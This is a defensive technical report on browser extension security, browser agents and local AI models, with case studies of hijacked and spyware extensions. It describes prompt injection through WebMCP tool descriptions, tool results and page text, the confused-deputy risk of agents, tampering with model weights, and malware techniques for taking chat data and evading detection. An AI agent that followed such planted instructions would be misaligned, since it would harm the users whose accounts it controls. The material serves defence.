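# Securing browser extension APIs and the supply chain of extensions and bundled AI models

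## Extensions, browser agents and local models: what they can do and who can attack them

A browser extension is a small program, such as an ad blocker, password manager or translation tool, that a user installs to change how the browser behaves or what web pages show. Two newer kinds of software run alongside extensions. Browser agents are AI systems that read web pages and act on them for the user, often in accounts where the user is already signed in. Local models are AI models that the browser or an extension downloads and runs on the user's machine.

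Securing extensions, browser agents and local models together involves two problems. The first is controlling which programs can reach the user's pages, the agent and the model, and through which interfaces. The second is securing the supply chain, the path by which extension code and model files travel from their developers to the computer that runs them.

### The parts of an extension

An extension is a bundle of files. According to Mozilla's *Anatomy of an extension*, the only file every extension must contain is the manifest, which gives the extension's name and version, lists the permissions it needs and points to the scripts that the browser should run. Google's *Manifest file format* describes two kinds of permissions. The first kind gives access to particular application programming interfaces (APIs), the sets of functions that the browser offers to extensions, such as those for storage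 or downloads. The second, host permissions, names the websites whose pages the extension may read and change. Developers write host permissions as address patterns, so a single entry can cover one site or the whole web, and Chrome asks the user to approve them at installation.

An extension's background worker, which Chrome's documentation calls a service worker, has most of the extension's authority. This script responds to browser events, such as a tab opening, and under the current version of the manifest format the browser unloads it when it is idle. The worker and the extension's own pages, such as the small window that opens from a toolbar button, can call any extension API that the extension has permission to use.

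Content scripts are the extension code that runs inside web pages. They read and change a page through the Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's live representation of the page's text, buttons and forms. Flavio Copes' *Content scripts* explains that they can call only a few extension APIs directly, mostly those for messaging and storage. They rely on the background worker for the rest.

By default, Chrome runs a content script in an isolated world, an environment with its own JavaScript variables and functions. In an example from Google's *Content scripts*, a page and a content script each define a variable named "greeting" with a different value, and each displays its greeting when the user clicks the same button. Both greetings appear because neither script can overwrite the other's variable. The two scripts still share the page itself, so the page can read any text the content script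 inserts. A developer can also choose to run a script in the main world, where the page's own scripts run. The script can then use the page's functions directly, but it loses access to extension APIs, and the page can interfere with it.

The parts of an extension coordinate by sending each other messages. Google's *Message passing* advises developers to trust content scripts less than the background worker, because a malicious page might compromise the process that runs the scripts. The worker should therefore treat every message from a content script as possibly written by an attacker. If the worker fetches whatever address or runs whatever command a message contains, the page may be able to use the worker's permissions.

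Messages can also come from other extensions, from web pages, and from ordinary programs on the computer through a channel called native messaging. A manifest entry named "externally_connectable" controls which extensions and web pages can connect. According to Google's documentation, if the developer leaves the entry out, no web page can connect, but every other installed extension can. This matters only if the extension contains code that listens for outside messages. A developer who has considered only hostile websites may overlook this access by other extensions.

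Finally, extensions change after installation. According to Google's *The Chrome Extension update lifecycle*, Chrome checks for new versions at startup and every few hours, and installs them once the extension is idle, meaning that its worker has stopped and none of its own pages is open. A constantly active extension may not update until the browser restarts. An update that stays within the existing permissions needs no action from the user. In effect, the user decides once to trust an extension, and its publisher (the person or company whose store account releases it) can then replace the code as often as they like. Some users and organisations also sideload extensions, installing them from outside the official store, which bypasses the store's checks.

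### Origins, and why extensions cross them

Browsers decide which web pages may access each other's data by comparing their origins. An origin is a page's scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number, and all three must match. In an example from W3C's *Same Origin Policy*, an http page from example.com cannot read an https page from the same host, because both the scheme and the port differ.

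The same-origin policy lets a person safely keep a webmail account open in one tab while visiting an unknown site in another. CS 161's *Same-Origin Policy* notes that without it, the unknown site could read the person's email or send messages in their name. Chrome reinforces the policy with Site Isolation, which puts pages from different sites in separate operating-system processes.

Browsers deliberately let extensions cross the barriers between origins. An extension with host permissions for both a webmail site and an unknown site can read both and carry data between them. An extension with permission for all sites faces hardly any barrier between origins, so the user's protection depends on the extension's code and on whoever controls its next update.

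### Two forms of browser agent

Some agents are part of the browser, such as auto browse, a function of the Gemini assistant in Google Chrome. The user describes a task, reviews a plan and starts the agent, which then scrolls, clicks and types in its own tab. When the feature appeared in January, the clicks happened on the user's device, but the model that chose them ran in the cloud (9to5Google, 2026). The agent can sign in to sites if the user agrees. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* explains that Google's password manager handles the sign-in and does not share the password with Gemini. McNeal (2026) reported on December 4 that Google had extended the feature from its two most expensive plans to the cheaper AI Plus plan in the United States and India. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counts Atlas, Comet and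 Copilot in Edge among the other browsers and assistants of this type.

Other agents come as extensions. A prominent one is Claude in Chrome, from the AI company Anthropic; the store listing for Anthropic's *Claude* showed nine million users in June 2026. Its permissions show roughly what an agent needs. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists "scripting" for reading page text, "tabs" for opening and switching tabs, "downloads" for saving and opening files, and "debugger" for clicking, typing and taking screenshots. The "debugger" permission is by far the most powerful, since it lets the extension operate the browser much as a person would.

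The agent can also run outside the extension. OpenClaw's *Chrome extension* lets the OpenClaw agent, a separate program, control tabs in the user's signed-in Chrome profile, again through the debugger interface. The extension has no chat window or prompt box of its own. Connecting this way also avoids the consent prompt that Chrome shows when an outside program asks to debug the browser remotely.

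Chrome protects built-in agents differently from agents installed as extensions. A built-in agent is part of the browser, and Chrome's security model forbids extensions from controlling the browser's own components. Chrome treats an agent in an extension like any other extension. It has a manifest, may accept messages from other extensions, and receives updates through the usual extension update channel, so anyone who takes control of that channel also controls the agent.

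### Three kinds of agent-facing API

An agent-facing API is one that serves a browser agent or an AI model in the browser. These APIs fall into three kinds, depending on what passes through them.

Some interfaces carry commands or content to an agent. An agent extension's message channels do this when a website, another extension or a desktop program can use them to start a task. WebMCP, a proposed web standard that Google (2026) has opened for public trial from Chrome 149, does this too. A site registers "tools", such as one for checking out of a shop, each with a description and a definition of its inputs. The agent can then call the tool instead of working out which buttons to press. By default, only agents can see these tools, and a site must name any other origin that may use them, according to Google's (2026) guidance for site developers.

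In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in content that an AI system will read, so that the system follows the attacker's wishes instead of the user's. This works because a language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of text, with no dependable boundary between them. Google (2026) warns agent developers of two routes through WebMCP. A hostile site can hide instructions in a tool's name or description, and an honest site can pass them on unknowingly when a tool's result includes a stranger's comment. Ordinary page text can also carry such instructions, whether or not the site uses WebMCP.

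Another kind of interface lets the agent act on the browser or the device. Agent extensions do this mainly through the debugger, tab and download functions. Built-in agents can have broader access. Chrome lets the Gemini web app read local files, take screenshots and use the camera and microphone when it loads in the browser's side panel. The same app has none of these privileges in an ordinary tab, so it matters a great deal what code can run inside the panel. Google has already fixed a flaw that let extensions run code there. A WebMCP tool also belongs in this category once the agent calls it, because the call may place an order or delete a record.

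The remaining kind exposes a local model to pages and extensions. Chrome's Prompt API, for example, lets a page or extension send requests to Gemini Nano, a language model that runs on the device. Google made the API available to extensions in Chrome 138 and to web pages in Chrome 148. According to Google's *The Prompt API* (2025), Chrome downloads the model separately from the browser, the first time an origin uses the API. The computer needs at least 22 gigabytes of free disk space. If free space later drops below 10 gigabytes, Chrome deletes the model and downloads it again when there is room. A frame from another origin can use the API only if the page that contains it grants access.

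Gemini Nano is a bundled model, an AI model that comes with or through a browser or extension and runs on the user's device. Such a model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers produced by training, which are stored in one or more large files. Through the Prompt API, Gemini Nano returns only text and cannot act by itself, so its influence depends on what the calling program does with the answer. An extension that uses it to label spam risks little if a label is wrong. But Google's sample agent for WebMCP can run on the local model instead of a cloud model, and a wrong or manipulated answer can then become an action on a website.

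### The confused deputy

Agents make attacks more serious because code that reaches an agent can use its authority. The same-origin policy may stop a page from reading the user's mailbox, but the page may be able to manipulate an agent that has access to it. Parker (2025) writes in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that compromising an unrestricted agent effectively bypasses Site Isolation and exposes data on the user's logged-in sites to theft.

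Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone who lacks its authority tricks it into using that authority for them. The background worker that acts on any message from a content script is one, and so is an agent that follows instructions in a product review. Checking the attacker's permissions does not help, because the bank or mail server receives the request from the deputy, which has the permissions to make it. Either the deputy has to establish who it is acting for, or someone has to limit what it can do when it gets this wrong.

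### Who the attackers are

Five attackers matter here, and they start from quite different positions.

- A malicious website controls its own pages and can often place text on honest ones, through reviews, comments or advertisements. It has no extension permissions. It can try to mislead an agent that reads its text, or an extension that accepts its messages.
- A malicious extension already on the machine has whatever permissions the user granted it. It can change the pages that an agent reads, and it can send messages to other extensions that have not shut it out.
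- Someone who has taken over a publisher, for example by stealing the password to its store account, can send an update to everyone who installed the extension in good faith.
- A publisher who turns bad can do the same with no theft involved. This includes a buyer who acquires a popular extension in order to exploit its users. There is no honest owner left to notice the change and raise the alarm.
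- Someone who tampers with a model before release alters its weights or its training data, so that the issuer distributes the altered model as its own.

Malware that runs with the user's full rights is a separate problem. It can usually read the browser's files directly, so it has little need for extensions or agents.

### Integrity, provenance and behaviour

Several of these attackers deliver their code through official channels, which limits what file checks can achieve. Three properties are easy to confuse.

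Integrity means that a file is bit for bit what its issuer released. To check this, the recipient usually computes the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes, and compares it with the hash the issuer announced. The check is only as reliable as the source of the announced hash, because an attacker who can replace both the file and the hash will pass it. Digital signatures address this problem by having the issuer sign the file with a private key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly these contents. Chrome's package format for extensions, CRX3, carries signatures for this purpose.

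Provenance is a verifiable record of who made a file, from what materials and by which process. A signature supplies a small part of that record by tying the file to a key, but it does not show which source code went into the file or whether the key's rightful owner signed it.

Good behaviour means that the program or model does what its users have been led to expect and nothing harmful beyond that. Neither a hash nor a record of origin can prove this.

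Suppose the developer of a note-taking extension with 50,000 users sells it. The buyer adds a few lines that copy the text of every page to their own server, then releases the next version. Google's *Auto update* states that Chrome requires an update to be signed with the same private key as the installed version. This update meets that requirement because the buyer acquired the use of the key along with the extension. Its integrity is intact because no one altered the package in transit, and a full record of its provenance would name the true publisher and source code. Even so, the update is spyware, and within hours it is running in thousands of browsers. Unit 42 reports having seen attackers hijack or buy legitimate extensions and then send malicious versions to existing users.

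Integrity checks still detect changes made to the file between the issuer and the user. Provenance records can expose a thief who uploads a package from their own computer when every genuine release comes from the project's build system. The remaining defences against the buyer in the example are to examine what the new code does and to have given the extension few permissions from the start.

Tampering is harder to find in a model than in an extension's code. A reviewer who opens the note-taking extension has some chance of finding the added lines, but a language model's weights are millions or billions of numbers, and no reviewer can read them to learn how the model will respond to a particular input. If someone tampered with the model before its issuer hashed and signed the file, every later integrity check will pass, because the user has received exactly the file that was signed.

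## How browser extensions have been compromised

Attackers have added malicious code to trusted extensions in five ways. Some tricked a publisher's employee into giving up access to the store account, some stole the key used to upload new versions, and some bought the extension from its developer. Some publishers ran a legitimate extension for years before using it against their users, and some established businesses added data collection in an ordinary update. With all five methods, the code reached users through the official store and the browser's automatic updates.

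Most of the user numbers in these cases are store install counts. They show how many browsers could have received the compromised version, which is usually more than the number of people who lost anything.

### A phished publisher account: Cyberhaven

Cyberhaven, a Californian company, makes software that stops employees from moving business data where it does not belong, partly through a Chrome extension. On 24 December 2024, a Cyberhaven employee fell for an email claiming that the extension was about to be removed from the Chrome Web Store for breaking the rules. According to DomainTools' *Cyberhaven Breach Likely Part of a Long-Term Criminal Campaign*, a link in the email led to a request to connect an application named "Privacy Policy Extension" to the employee's Google account.

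The request used OAuth, which lets a person allow an outside application to act in their account without giving it the password. Red Canary's *Browser threats* notes that the login page was Google's own and that the application asked for access to the Chrome Web Store. Once the employee agreed, the attacker could publish a new version of the extension. Much of the usual advice about phishing doesn't help against this attack. The address in the browser was genuine and the attacker never needed the password, so a password manager would not have warned the employee.

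Cyberhaven's chief executive, Howard Ting (2024), reports in *Cyberhaven's Chrome extension security incident and what we're doing about it* that the malicious version, 24.10.4, was active from 1:32 UTC on 25 December to 2:50 UTC on 26 December, a little over 25 hours. Cyberhaven's security team noticed it after 22 hours and, Ting says, removed it within 60 minutes. The code stayed active for about two hours after the removal, probably because browsers that already had it kept running it until the clean version arrived.

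The attacker had added one content script. Red Canary found that it ran as soon as a page began to load and sent the user's Facebook session cookies and login tokens to the attacker's server. A session cookie is data that keeps someone signed in, and anyone who copies it can often enter the account without a password. Ting's early findings were that the attacker wanted logins to social media advertising and AI platforms. Security Boulevard (2025) reports that the code also captured QR codes, which some sites use as a second login factor.

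Cyberhaven was one of many victims, and the reported count rose quickly. SiliconANGLE's *Hackers compromise Chrome extensions with 400,000+ users* (2024) gave an early figure in its headline. ADGM (2025), the Abu Dhabi financial centre, circulated a UAE Cyber Security Council notice in which the total grows from 16 extensions and 600,000 users to 36 extensions and 2.6 million users. Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025) cites a similar figure from the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, over 30 other extensions with more than 2.6 million users, but calls these extensions only "potentially compromised".

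Security Boulevard reports that by 5 December, almost three weeks before the email reached Cyberhaven, the researcher Denis Podgurskii had warned on LinkedIn about the same kind of OAuth attack.

Ting says that the attacker touched neither Cyberhaven's build system nor its signing keys. The attacker needed neither, because the store accepted whatever the authorised account uploaded. Afterwards Cyberhaven barred employees from approving OAuth applications without a security review, began removing its senior developers' standing access to the store, and started forwarding the store's release notices to its security team. The company complained that the store did not let it sign the extension itself. Upload signing, under which the store rejects any package without the publisher's own signature, would have blocked this attack.

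### A stolen upload key: Trust Wallet

Trust Wallet, which makes software for holding cryptocurrency, says the compromise of its browser extension likely began with Sha1-Hulud, an outbreak of malicious code in November 2025. The code spread through npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, and The Hacker News (2025) describes the outbreak as the second of its kind. Trust Wallet says the outbreak exposed secrets its developers kept on the code-hosting site GitHub. These gave the attacker the extension's source code and its Chrome Web Store API key, a credential that lets a program upload new versions without anyone logging in. Trust Wallet says it has high confidence that the outbreak and the compromise are connected, though its investigation was still open when it published this account.

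In December the attacker registered a plausible web address, metrics-trustwallet.com, and built a version 2.68 by adding code to an earlier copy of the genuine extension. Trust Wallet requires an internal review before each release, but the stolen key let the attacker upload directly to the store. Google's reviewers or their tools approved the package, and the store published it automatically on 24 December. When a user opened the extension and logged in, the added code could read the wallet's secrets and move the money.

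The loss is easier to measure here than in any other case because cryptocurrency transactions are public. Trust Wallet counts 2,520 drained wallets and about $8.5 million in losses. Red Canary's $7 million figure comes from an earlier estimate. The number of victims is less certain than the wallet count suggests, since over 5,000 people claimed compensation and Trust Wallet believes many of the claims were duplicates or false.

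On 25 December, outside investigators known as 0xAkinator and ZachXBT publicly reported the thefts. A partner company and Trust Wallet's own systems also sent alerts. Other researchers flooded the attacker's server with traffic to knock it offline. Trust Wallet then re-released the clean version 2.67 as 2.69 so that browsers would accept it as an update. It delayed its public announcement until that version was available, reasoning that users needed something safe to update to. People who opened the wallet in the meantime had no warning from the company. Users were at risk until 11:00 UTC on 26 December.

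Upload signing could also have stopped this attack, but only if Trust Wallet had kept the signing key separate from the secrets that leaked. Training employees to recognise phishing would not have helped, because the attacker did not need to deceive anyone at the company.

### A change of owner: The Great Suspender and Stylish

The Great Suspender saved memory by putting unused browser tabs to sleep, and about two million people used it. Its developer sold it in 2020 to an unknown buyer. Users later found that a new version loaded code from outside servers, and Google disabled the extension as malware in February 2021.

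Stylish, an extension for changing the appearance of websites, is an older example of the same problem. According to isotope13's incident catalogue, its new owner used it to collect the browsing history of two million users from 1 January 2017 to 4 July 2018. Browsing history can be sensitive because some web addresses give access to whatever they point to. The addresses that Stylish sent out included password reset tokens and links to medical records.

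Robert Heaton, a user of the Stylish extension, noticed the requests his browser was making when he looked at his own network traffic. He published his findings on 2 July 2018, which led Mozilla and Google to remove the extension within two days.

According to Red Canary, such sales keep happening because it is hard to earn money from an extension, and an honest developer may welcome an offer.

### Publishers who turn after years: ShadyPanda

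In the cases above, someone other than the original developer was responsible. The security company Koi reported that an operator it calls ShadyPanda published extensions for seven years and infected 4.3 million Chrome and Edge users.

Koi reports that in 2023 the operator released 145 wallpaper and productivity extensions that inserted affiliate codes when users visited shops such as Amazon and eBay, to earn commissions on their purchases. In early 2024 the operator moved on to redirecting searches and recording what people typed in the search box. The extension stores removed those extensions within weeks or months.

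The next phase took longer to attract attention. It involved five extensions that had worked as advertised for years, three of them dating from 2018 and 2019. One, a cleaning tool called Clean Master, had more than 200,000 installs and Google's featured and verified badges. In mid-2024, when the five had about 300,000 users in total, an update added a backdoor. Every hour, each extension downloaded whatever JavaScript it found on a server and ran it with the extension's full permissions.

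The backdoor let the operator change the extensions' behaviour every hour without submitting an update for store review. When Koi examined it, the downloaded code recorded every address the user visited and sent the list out in encrypted form. It also switched to harmless behaviour if someone opened the browser's developer tools. The extensions ran the downloaded code in their own JavaScript interpreter, which bypassed the browser's restrictions on where executable code may come from.

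Koi also links the operator to five Edge extensions with four million installs in total. The largest, a new-tab page called WeTab, had three million installs and sent the web addresses users visited, their searches and their mouse clicks to servers in China. All five were still in Microsoft's store when Koi published its report on 1 December 2025.

Koi says in its summary that all five Edge extensions collect data, but in its detailed account it describes only two as comprehensive spyware. WeTab is one of the two, so most of the headline total of four million remains even if only those two are counted. Koi attributes the extensions to a single operator because they share servers, have similar code signing and disguise their code in the same ways. This evidence reasonably supports a common operator, but it is weaker support for the idea that someone planned the attack back in 2018, since the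 extensions might have changed hands or their owner might have changed plans. Koi recommends monitoring extensions after installation, and it sells a service that does this.

Other publishers have also waited before making their extensions malicious, though not for as long. Red Canary describes two extensions named Phantom Shuttle, which had been in the Chrome store since 2017 and 2023. Their version of 15 December 2025 stole passwords for more than 170 platforms, including GitHub and Amazon's cloud service, and researchers exposed them a week later. ThaiCERT's *Fake TikTok Downloader Extensions on Chrome and Edge* (2026) reports on StealTok, a campaign that reached more than 130,000 users. Many of its extensions showed no malicious behavior for their first six to twelve months.

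### Data collection in an ordinary update: Urban VPN and ModHeader

A virtual private network (VPN) routes a user's traffic through another server, usually for privacy. Urban VPN Proxy, a free VPN extension, had six million Chrome users, a 4.7-star rating and Google's "Featured" badge. On 9 July 2025 its publisher released version 5.5.0, which began copying users' conversations with AI chatbots. Koi found the extension while searching for ones that could read such conversations, and had expected to find only obscure ones.

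The copying worked in four steps.

1. The extension watched the user's tabs. When the user opened one of ten AI services, among them ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, it placed a script written for that service into the page.
2. The script replaced "fetch" and "XMLHttpRequest", the functions through which a page exchanges data with its server. Everything the user sent or received then passed through the extension's code. A script in an isolated world could not have done this.
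3. The script picked out the prompts, the answers, the times and the conversation identifiers, and passed them to a content script.
4. The content script handed them to the background worker, which compressed them and sent them to Urban VPN's servers.

The collection ran whether or not the VPN was on, and users had to uninstall the extension to stop it because no setting turned it off. Koi found the same code in seven more of the publisher's listings, bringing the total to just over eight million users on Chrome and Edge. When Koi published its findings on 15 December, the collection had been running for five months and the extension was still in the store.

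It is debatable whether this counts as a compromise, because the company had disclosed some of it. A consent screen mentioned "ChatAI communication" and presented the collection as protection. In its privacy policy, the company said that it collected prompts and answers and disclosed prompts "for marketing analytics purposes". But people who had installed the extension before July 2025 never saw the new consent screen, and the developer declared in the store listing that it did not sell data to third parties outside approved uses. The publisher is affiliated with BiScience, a data broker, and Google's rules forbid passing user data to data brokers. Koi found the collection in the code, but based its claim that the data was sold on the wording of the privacy policy.

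A year after Urban VPN's update, a hidden capability to exfiltrate data came to light in ModHeader, a web developer tool that changes the headers of web requests. In *Hidden Exfiltration Capability Discovered in a Trusted, 900,000-User Chrome Web store Extension*, Kelly, Moor and colleagues (2026) describe what the British security firm Stripe OLT found in version 7.0.18 while responding to an incident. The first clues were minor, such as a misspelling in the extension author's address and references to two web domains unrelated to the product.

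The extension contained a complete but inactive system for collecting browsing history. The code could record up to 1,000 domains a user visited, encrypt them and upload them about once a day to a server at stanfordstudies.com, which has no connection with Stanford University. Each browser would upload at a slightly different time, so that an organisation would not see a burst of identical traffic. Before collecting anything, the code checked whether the browser was on a list, which was empty in this version. A later update could have filled the list without asking for any new permission.

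Other functions were active, reporting each installation, update and removal to an advertising service and storing details of real web requests on the user's machine. The report indicates that ModHeader was already tracking its users to some extent and was ready to take their browsing history. Kelly and colleagues did not observe it taking that history, and ThaiCERT's *Google and Microsoft Remove ModHeader Extension After Hidden Code Found* (2026) also reports no evidence that collected data had left users' machines.

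Kelly and colleagues also ruled out a forgery. An extension from the Chrome store comes with a signed list of hashes for its files. The team divided the suspicious script into blocks of 4,096 bytes, hashed each block and combined the hashes until one remained. The result matched the value that Google's store had signed. The investigators could therefore show that the code came from the official listing, but the signature did not protect users. Automated reputation services did not protect them either, and one score was as high as 95 out of 100.

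Google removed the extension on 10 July 2026. Sources differ on when Microsoft removed it. OffSeq's *1.6 Million combined installs famous extension ModHeader* gives 3 July. TechRadar gives 3 June but also says that Google followed a week later, so June is probably a mistake for July. TechRadar also reports 700,000 Edge users, in addition to the 900,000 on Chrome.

It is unclear how long the hidden code had been there. Users complained in 2023 that ModHeader was inserting advertisements into search results, and reports from that time mention a new owner, though Kelly and colleagues treat the change of ownership as unconfirmed. If it did happen, ModHeader would also belong with Stylish among the extensions that changed owners.

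### Campaigns aimed at people who use AI

Urban VPN's publisher added chat collection to an established product. Other operators built extensions to collect chats and presented them as AI assistants. These extensions were malicious from the start, so the operators did not have to hijack or buy existing ones.

Microsoft investigated two browser extensions whose names mentioned ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. They imitated a legitimate extension called AITOPIA and were reportedly installed about 900,000 times. Microsoft detected their activity in more than 20,000 organisations. The extensions logged excerpts of AI chats and almost every address the user visited, including internal company sites, and uploaded this data at intervals. Users could decline the data collection at first, but later updates switched it on again.

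Microsoft also saw browsers with built-in agents download these extensions without the user's explicit approval, which it attributes to the extensions' convincing names and descriptions. Microsoft does not name the browsers or say how many cases it saw, so the scale is unknown. This still matters for defenders because users' caution in choosing extensions did not protect them in these cases.

AiFrame, which the security company LayerX uncovered, used a different design. Kahllon's *AiFrame* explains that the extensions displayed a page from the operator's server in an iframe (a frame that shows one web page inside another) instead of containing the assistant they advertised. They also passed requests from that page to the browser's extension functions. The operator could therefore change what users saw and what the extensions did without releasing a new version, and a reviewer who examined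 the package would have found only the code that loaded the page and relayed its requests.

Underhill (2026), in *260K Users Exposed in AI Extension Scam*, counts 30 extensions and more than 260,000 users, matching LayerX's figure. Botcrawl's *AiFrame Fake AI Chrome Extensions Tied to tapnetic.pro Hit 300,000 Users* gives a higher total, but LayerX did the original research. Botcrawl adds that some of the extensions read the text of emails in Gmail. Removing the extensions achieved little at first. According to eWeek's *Fake AI Chrome Extensions Exposed 260,000 Users, Targeting Gmail*, one extension was removed from the store in February 2025, and an identical copy appeared under a new identifier within two weeks.

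Ordinary theft has continued alongside these campaigns. *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads* (Zanki, 2026) reported on 27 August that the security company Socket had found 18 malicious Chrome extensions and one for Edge. Their payloads included code that empties cryptocurrency wallets (a wallet drainer) and code that steals login details.

### The Context.ai extension and the Vercel breach

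In April 2026 Vercel, which hosts websites for other businesses, disclosed that an intruder had entered its internal systems through Context.ai, a start-up that makes AI tools for office work. Some accounts trace the breach to Context.ai's Chrome extension. The Hacker News (2026) reports that OX Security, a security company, attributes the initial access to a Vercel employee who installed the extension and signed in with a work account. Aikido, another security company, describes the breach as a supply-chain attack that began with an unapproved extension.

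The two companies involved describe the incident differently. Vercel (2026) says that the attacker used the compromise of Context.ai to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, and from there the employee's Vercel account. The attacker could then read customers' settings, some of which contained passwords and keys. Vercel's bulletin lists a particular OAuth application for administrators to look for, and does not mention an extension.

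Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) reports that an intruder broke into the company's cloud servers in March and probably stole OAuth tokens, the credentials its software used to act in users' accounts. The employee had signed up for Context.ai's office suite with a Vercel account and granted "Allow All" permissions. The update does not mention an extension either. According to findings by the firm Hudson Rock, reported by CyberScoop and The Hacker News, the intruder may have used logins that malware stole from a Context.ai employee's computer in February.

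In Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026), Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security explains how he identified the company behind the application that Vercel had left unnamed. He found an old store listing for Context.ai's extension, with an OAuth grant from the same Google account as that application. The extension's grant was separate, with a different identifier from the one Vercel published, and allowed it to read Google Drive files.

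The extension disappeared from the store on 27 March. Context.ai says it shut down its consumer product after the March break-in, which could explain the removal even if the extension contained no malware.

On this evidence, the extension was at most the place where the employee signed in. The attacker stole the token from Context.ai's servers, and none of these accounts shows that anyone altered the extension or used it to carry out the intrusion. The Vercel breach involved an overly broad OAuth grant, and Vercel could have prevented it by requiring an administrator to approve such grants, as Cyberhaven decided to do after its own breach.

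### Incidents and controls

How long an attack lasted depended largely on who was behind it. When outsiders stole a publisher's access, as at Cyberhaven and Trust Wallet, someone noticed within about a day, because an honest owner was watching the releases or customers were losing money. When the publisher was responsible, discovery usually took much longer: five months for Urban VPN, over a year for Clean Master and eighteen months for Stylish. Phantom Shuttle was an exception, discovered after one week. Delaying updates by a few days would therefore have protected most users from attacks that used stolen access, but would have done little against attacks by publishers.

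Red Canary recommends that organisations allow only approved extensions and hold each one at a fixed version until someone has examined the next. It points out that comparing manifests would have flagged the script added to Cyberhaven's extension. The same check would have missed the switch in ModHeader, which needed no change to the manifest. Approval lists offer more protection against unfamiliar extensions, such as the fake AI assistants, than against a popular tool that has already passed review.

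In the last column of the table, "No" means that neither the browser's check of the package nor upload signing would have caught the incident.

| Incident | Route of entry | Control that could have stopped or shortened it | Could a signature check have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberhaven, December 2024 | Phished store account | Administrator approval of OAuth grants; delayed updates; manifest comparison | Yes, with upload signing |
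| Trust Wallet, December 2025 | Stolen upload key | Better protection of the upload key; delayed updates | Yes, with upload signing and a separately stored key |
| The Great Suspender, 2020–2021 | Sale | Fresh review when the owner changes | **No** |
| Stylish, 2017–2018 | Sale | Fresh review when the owner changes; monitoring of network traffic | **No** |
| ShadyPanda's Clean Master group, 2024–2025 | Publisher turned | Monitoring after approval; blocking of downloaded code | **No** |
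| ShadyPanda's WeTab group, 2023–2025 | Data collection by the publisher | Approval list; monitoring of network traffic | **No** |
| Phantom Shuttle, December 2025 | Publisher turned | Approval list; updates delayed by more than a week | **No** |
| StealTok, reported April 2026 | Publisher turned | Approval list; monitoring after approval | **No** |
| Urban VPN, July 2025 | Feature added in an update | Blocking the extension's access to AI sites; enforcement of store data rules | **No** |
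| ModHeader, July 2026 | Feature added in an update | Examination of the code before each update | **No** |
| Fake AI assistants reported by Microsoft, 2026 | Malicious from the start | Approval list; user confirmation before an agent installs anything | **No** |
| AiFrame, February 2026 | Malicious from the start | Approval list; ban on interfaces loaded from a server | **No** |
| Socket's 19 extensions, August 2026 | Depends on the extension | Approval list; rapid removal from browsers | Only if an outsider uploaded the code |
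| Vercel, April 2026 | OAuth token stolen from a supplier | Administrator approval of OAuth grants | **No** (no sign of a tampered extension) |

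## Cutting an extension's access to what its task needs

A signature check would have caught only a few of the compromises described above. In the rest, the damage depended on the permissions the extension already had. To limit that damage in advance, developers and reviewers have to start with the manifest. Developers can request fewer permissions, and reviewers can reject an extension that requests more than its task needs.

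### Reading a manifest line by line

*Declare permissions*, a page in Google's Chrome for Developers documentation, describes five manifest entries that determine most of what an extension can reach. Two are the "permissions" and "host_permissions" lists. Two more, "optional_permissions" and "optional_host_permissions", list what the extension may request later, while the user is working with it. The fifth, "content_scripts", names the scripts that Chrome runs automatically and, under "matches", the sites where each one runs.

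For each line of the manifest that requests access, a reviewer should ask which feature would stop working without it. If nobody can name one, the developer should delete the line. Chrome for Developers' *Protect user privacy* tells developers not to "future proof" an extension by requesting access for features they haven't built yet.

The sites listed for content scripts and those listed under "host_permissions" need to be read together, because a content script can read and change pages on the sites it matches even if the extension has no host permission for them. A host permission gives the background worker further abilities, such as fetching a site's data, reading its cookies or injecting more scripts. An extension can therefore have a short "host_permissions" list and still run a content script on every page the user opens. The browser also ignores the path in a host permission, according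 to *Extension Permissions* from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, Edge and Brave. An entry for one folder of a site covers the whole site.

Some powers appear outside these five entries. Besides "externally_connectable", reviewers should look for "chrome_settings_overrides", which can replace the user's search engine. Unit 42 found that Chat AI for Chrome, a supposed chat assistant, used this setting to send every search through its own site.

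### The powerful permissions and their narrower alternatives

The warnings Chrome shows at installation are a poor guide to what a permission allows. The table gives the wording from Chrome for Developers' *Permissions*. Several powerful functions have no warning of their own because they work only on sites the extension can already access, and Chrome warns about access to those sites instead.

| Manifest entry | Warning | Does it need host permission? |
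|---|---|---|
| All sites ("<all_urls>") | "Read and change all your data on all websites" | It is one |
| "scripting" | None | Yes, or "activeTab" |
| "cookies" | None | Yes |
| "declarativeNetRequest" | "Block content on any page" | Only to redirect requests or change headers |
| "declarativeNetRequestWithHostAccess" | None | Yes, for every action |
| "debugger" | "Access the page debugger backend", plus the all-sites warning | No |
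| "nativeMessaging" | "Communicate with cooperating native applications" | No |

All-sites access covers webmail, banking and internal company pages from the moment each page opens. Many extensions need only the page the user is looking at, and "activeTab" gives them that. It takes effect when the user clicks the extension's button, picks its menu item, presses its keyboard shortcut or accepts its suggestion in the address bar. Access ends when the user closes the tab or moves to another site. Chrome for Developers gives the example of a web clipper, which saves pages for later. Someone who hijacks a clipper with all-sites access gets access to every page at once, but with "activeTab" they have to wait for the user to clip something.

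Granting access only when the user clicks doesn't suit an ad blocker, which has to work before anyone clicks. An extension that serves a few known sites can request access to just those sites. One that might be useful anywhere can declare access to all sites as optional, and request access to a single site when the user turns the feature on there. A user who refuses loses that feature but keeps the rest of the extension.

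The "scripting" permission lets an extension inject code into a page at any time, including into the main world. When combined with "activeTab", the permission covers only pages the user has chosen. For an extension that runs on only one site, a content script declared in the manifest is easier to review, because the manifest shows which file runs where.

The "cookies" permission gives an extension access to the cookies of every site in its host list, including session cookies that the site's own scripts cannot read. Few tasks need this. An extension that only needs to check whether the user is signed in to its own service can send a request to that service, or at least list it as the only host.

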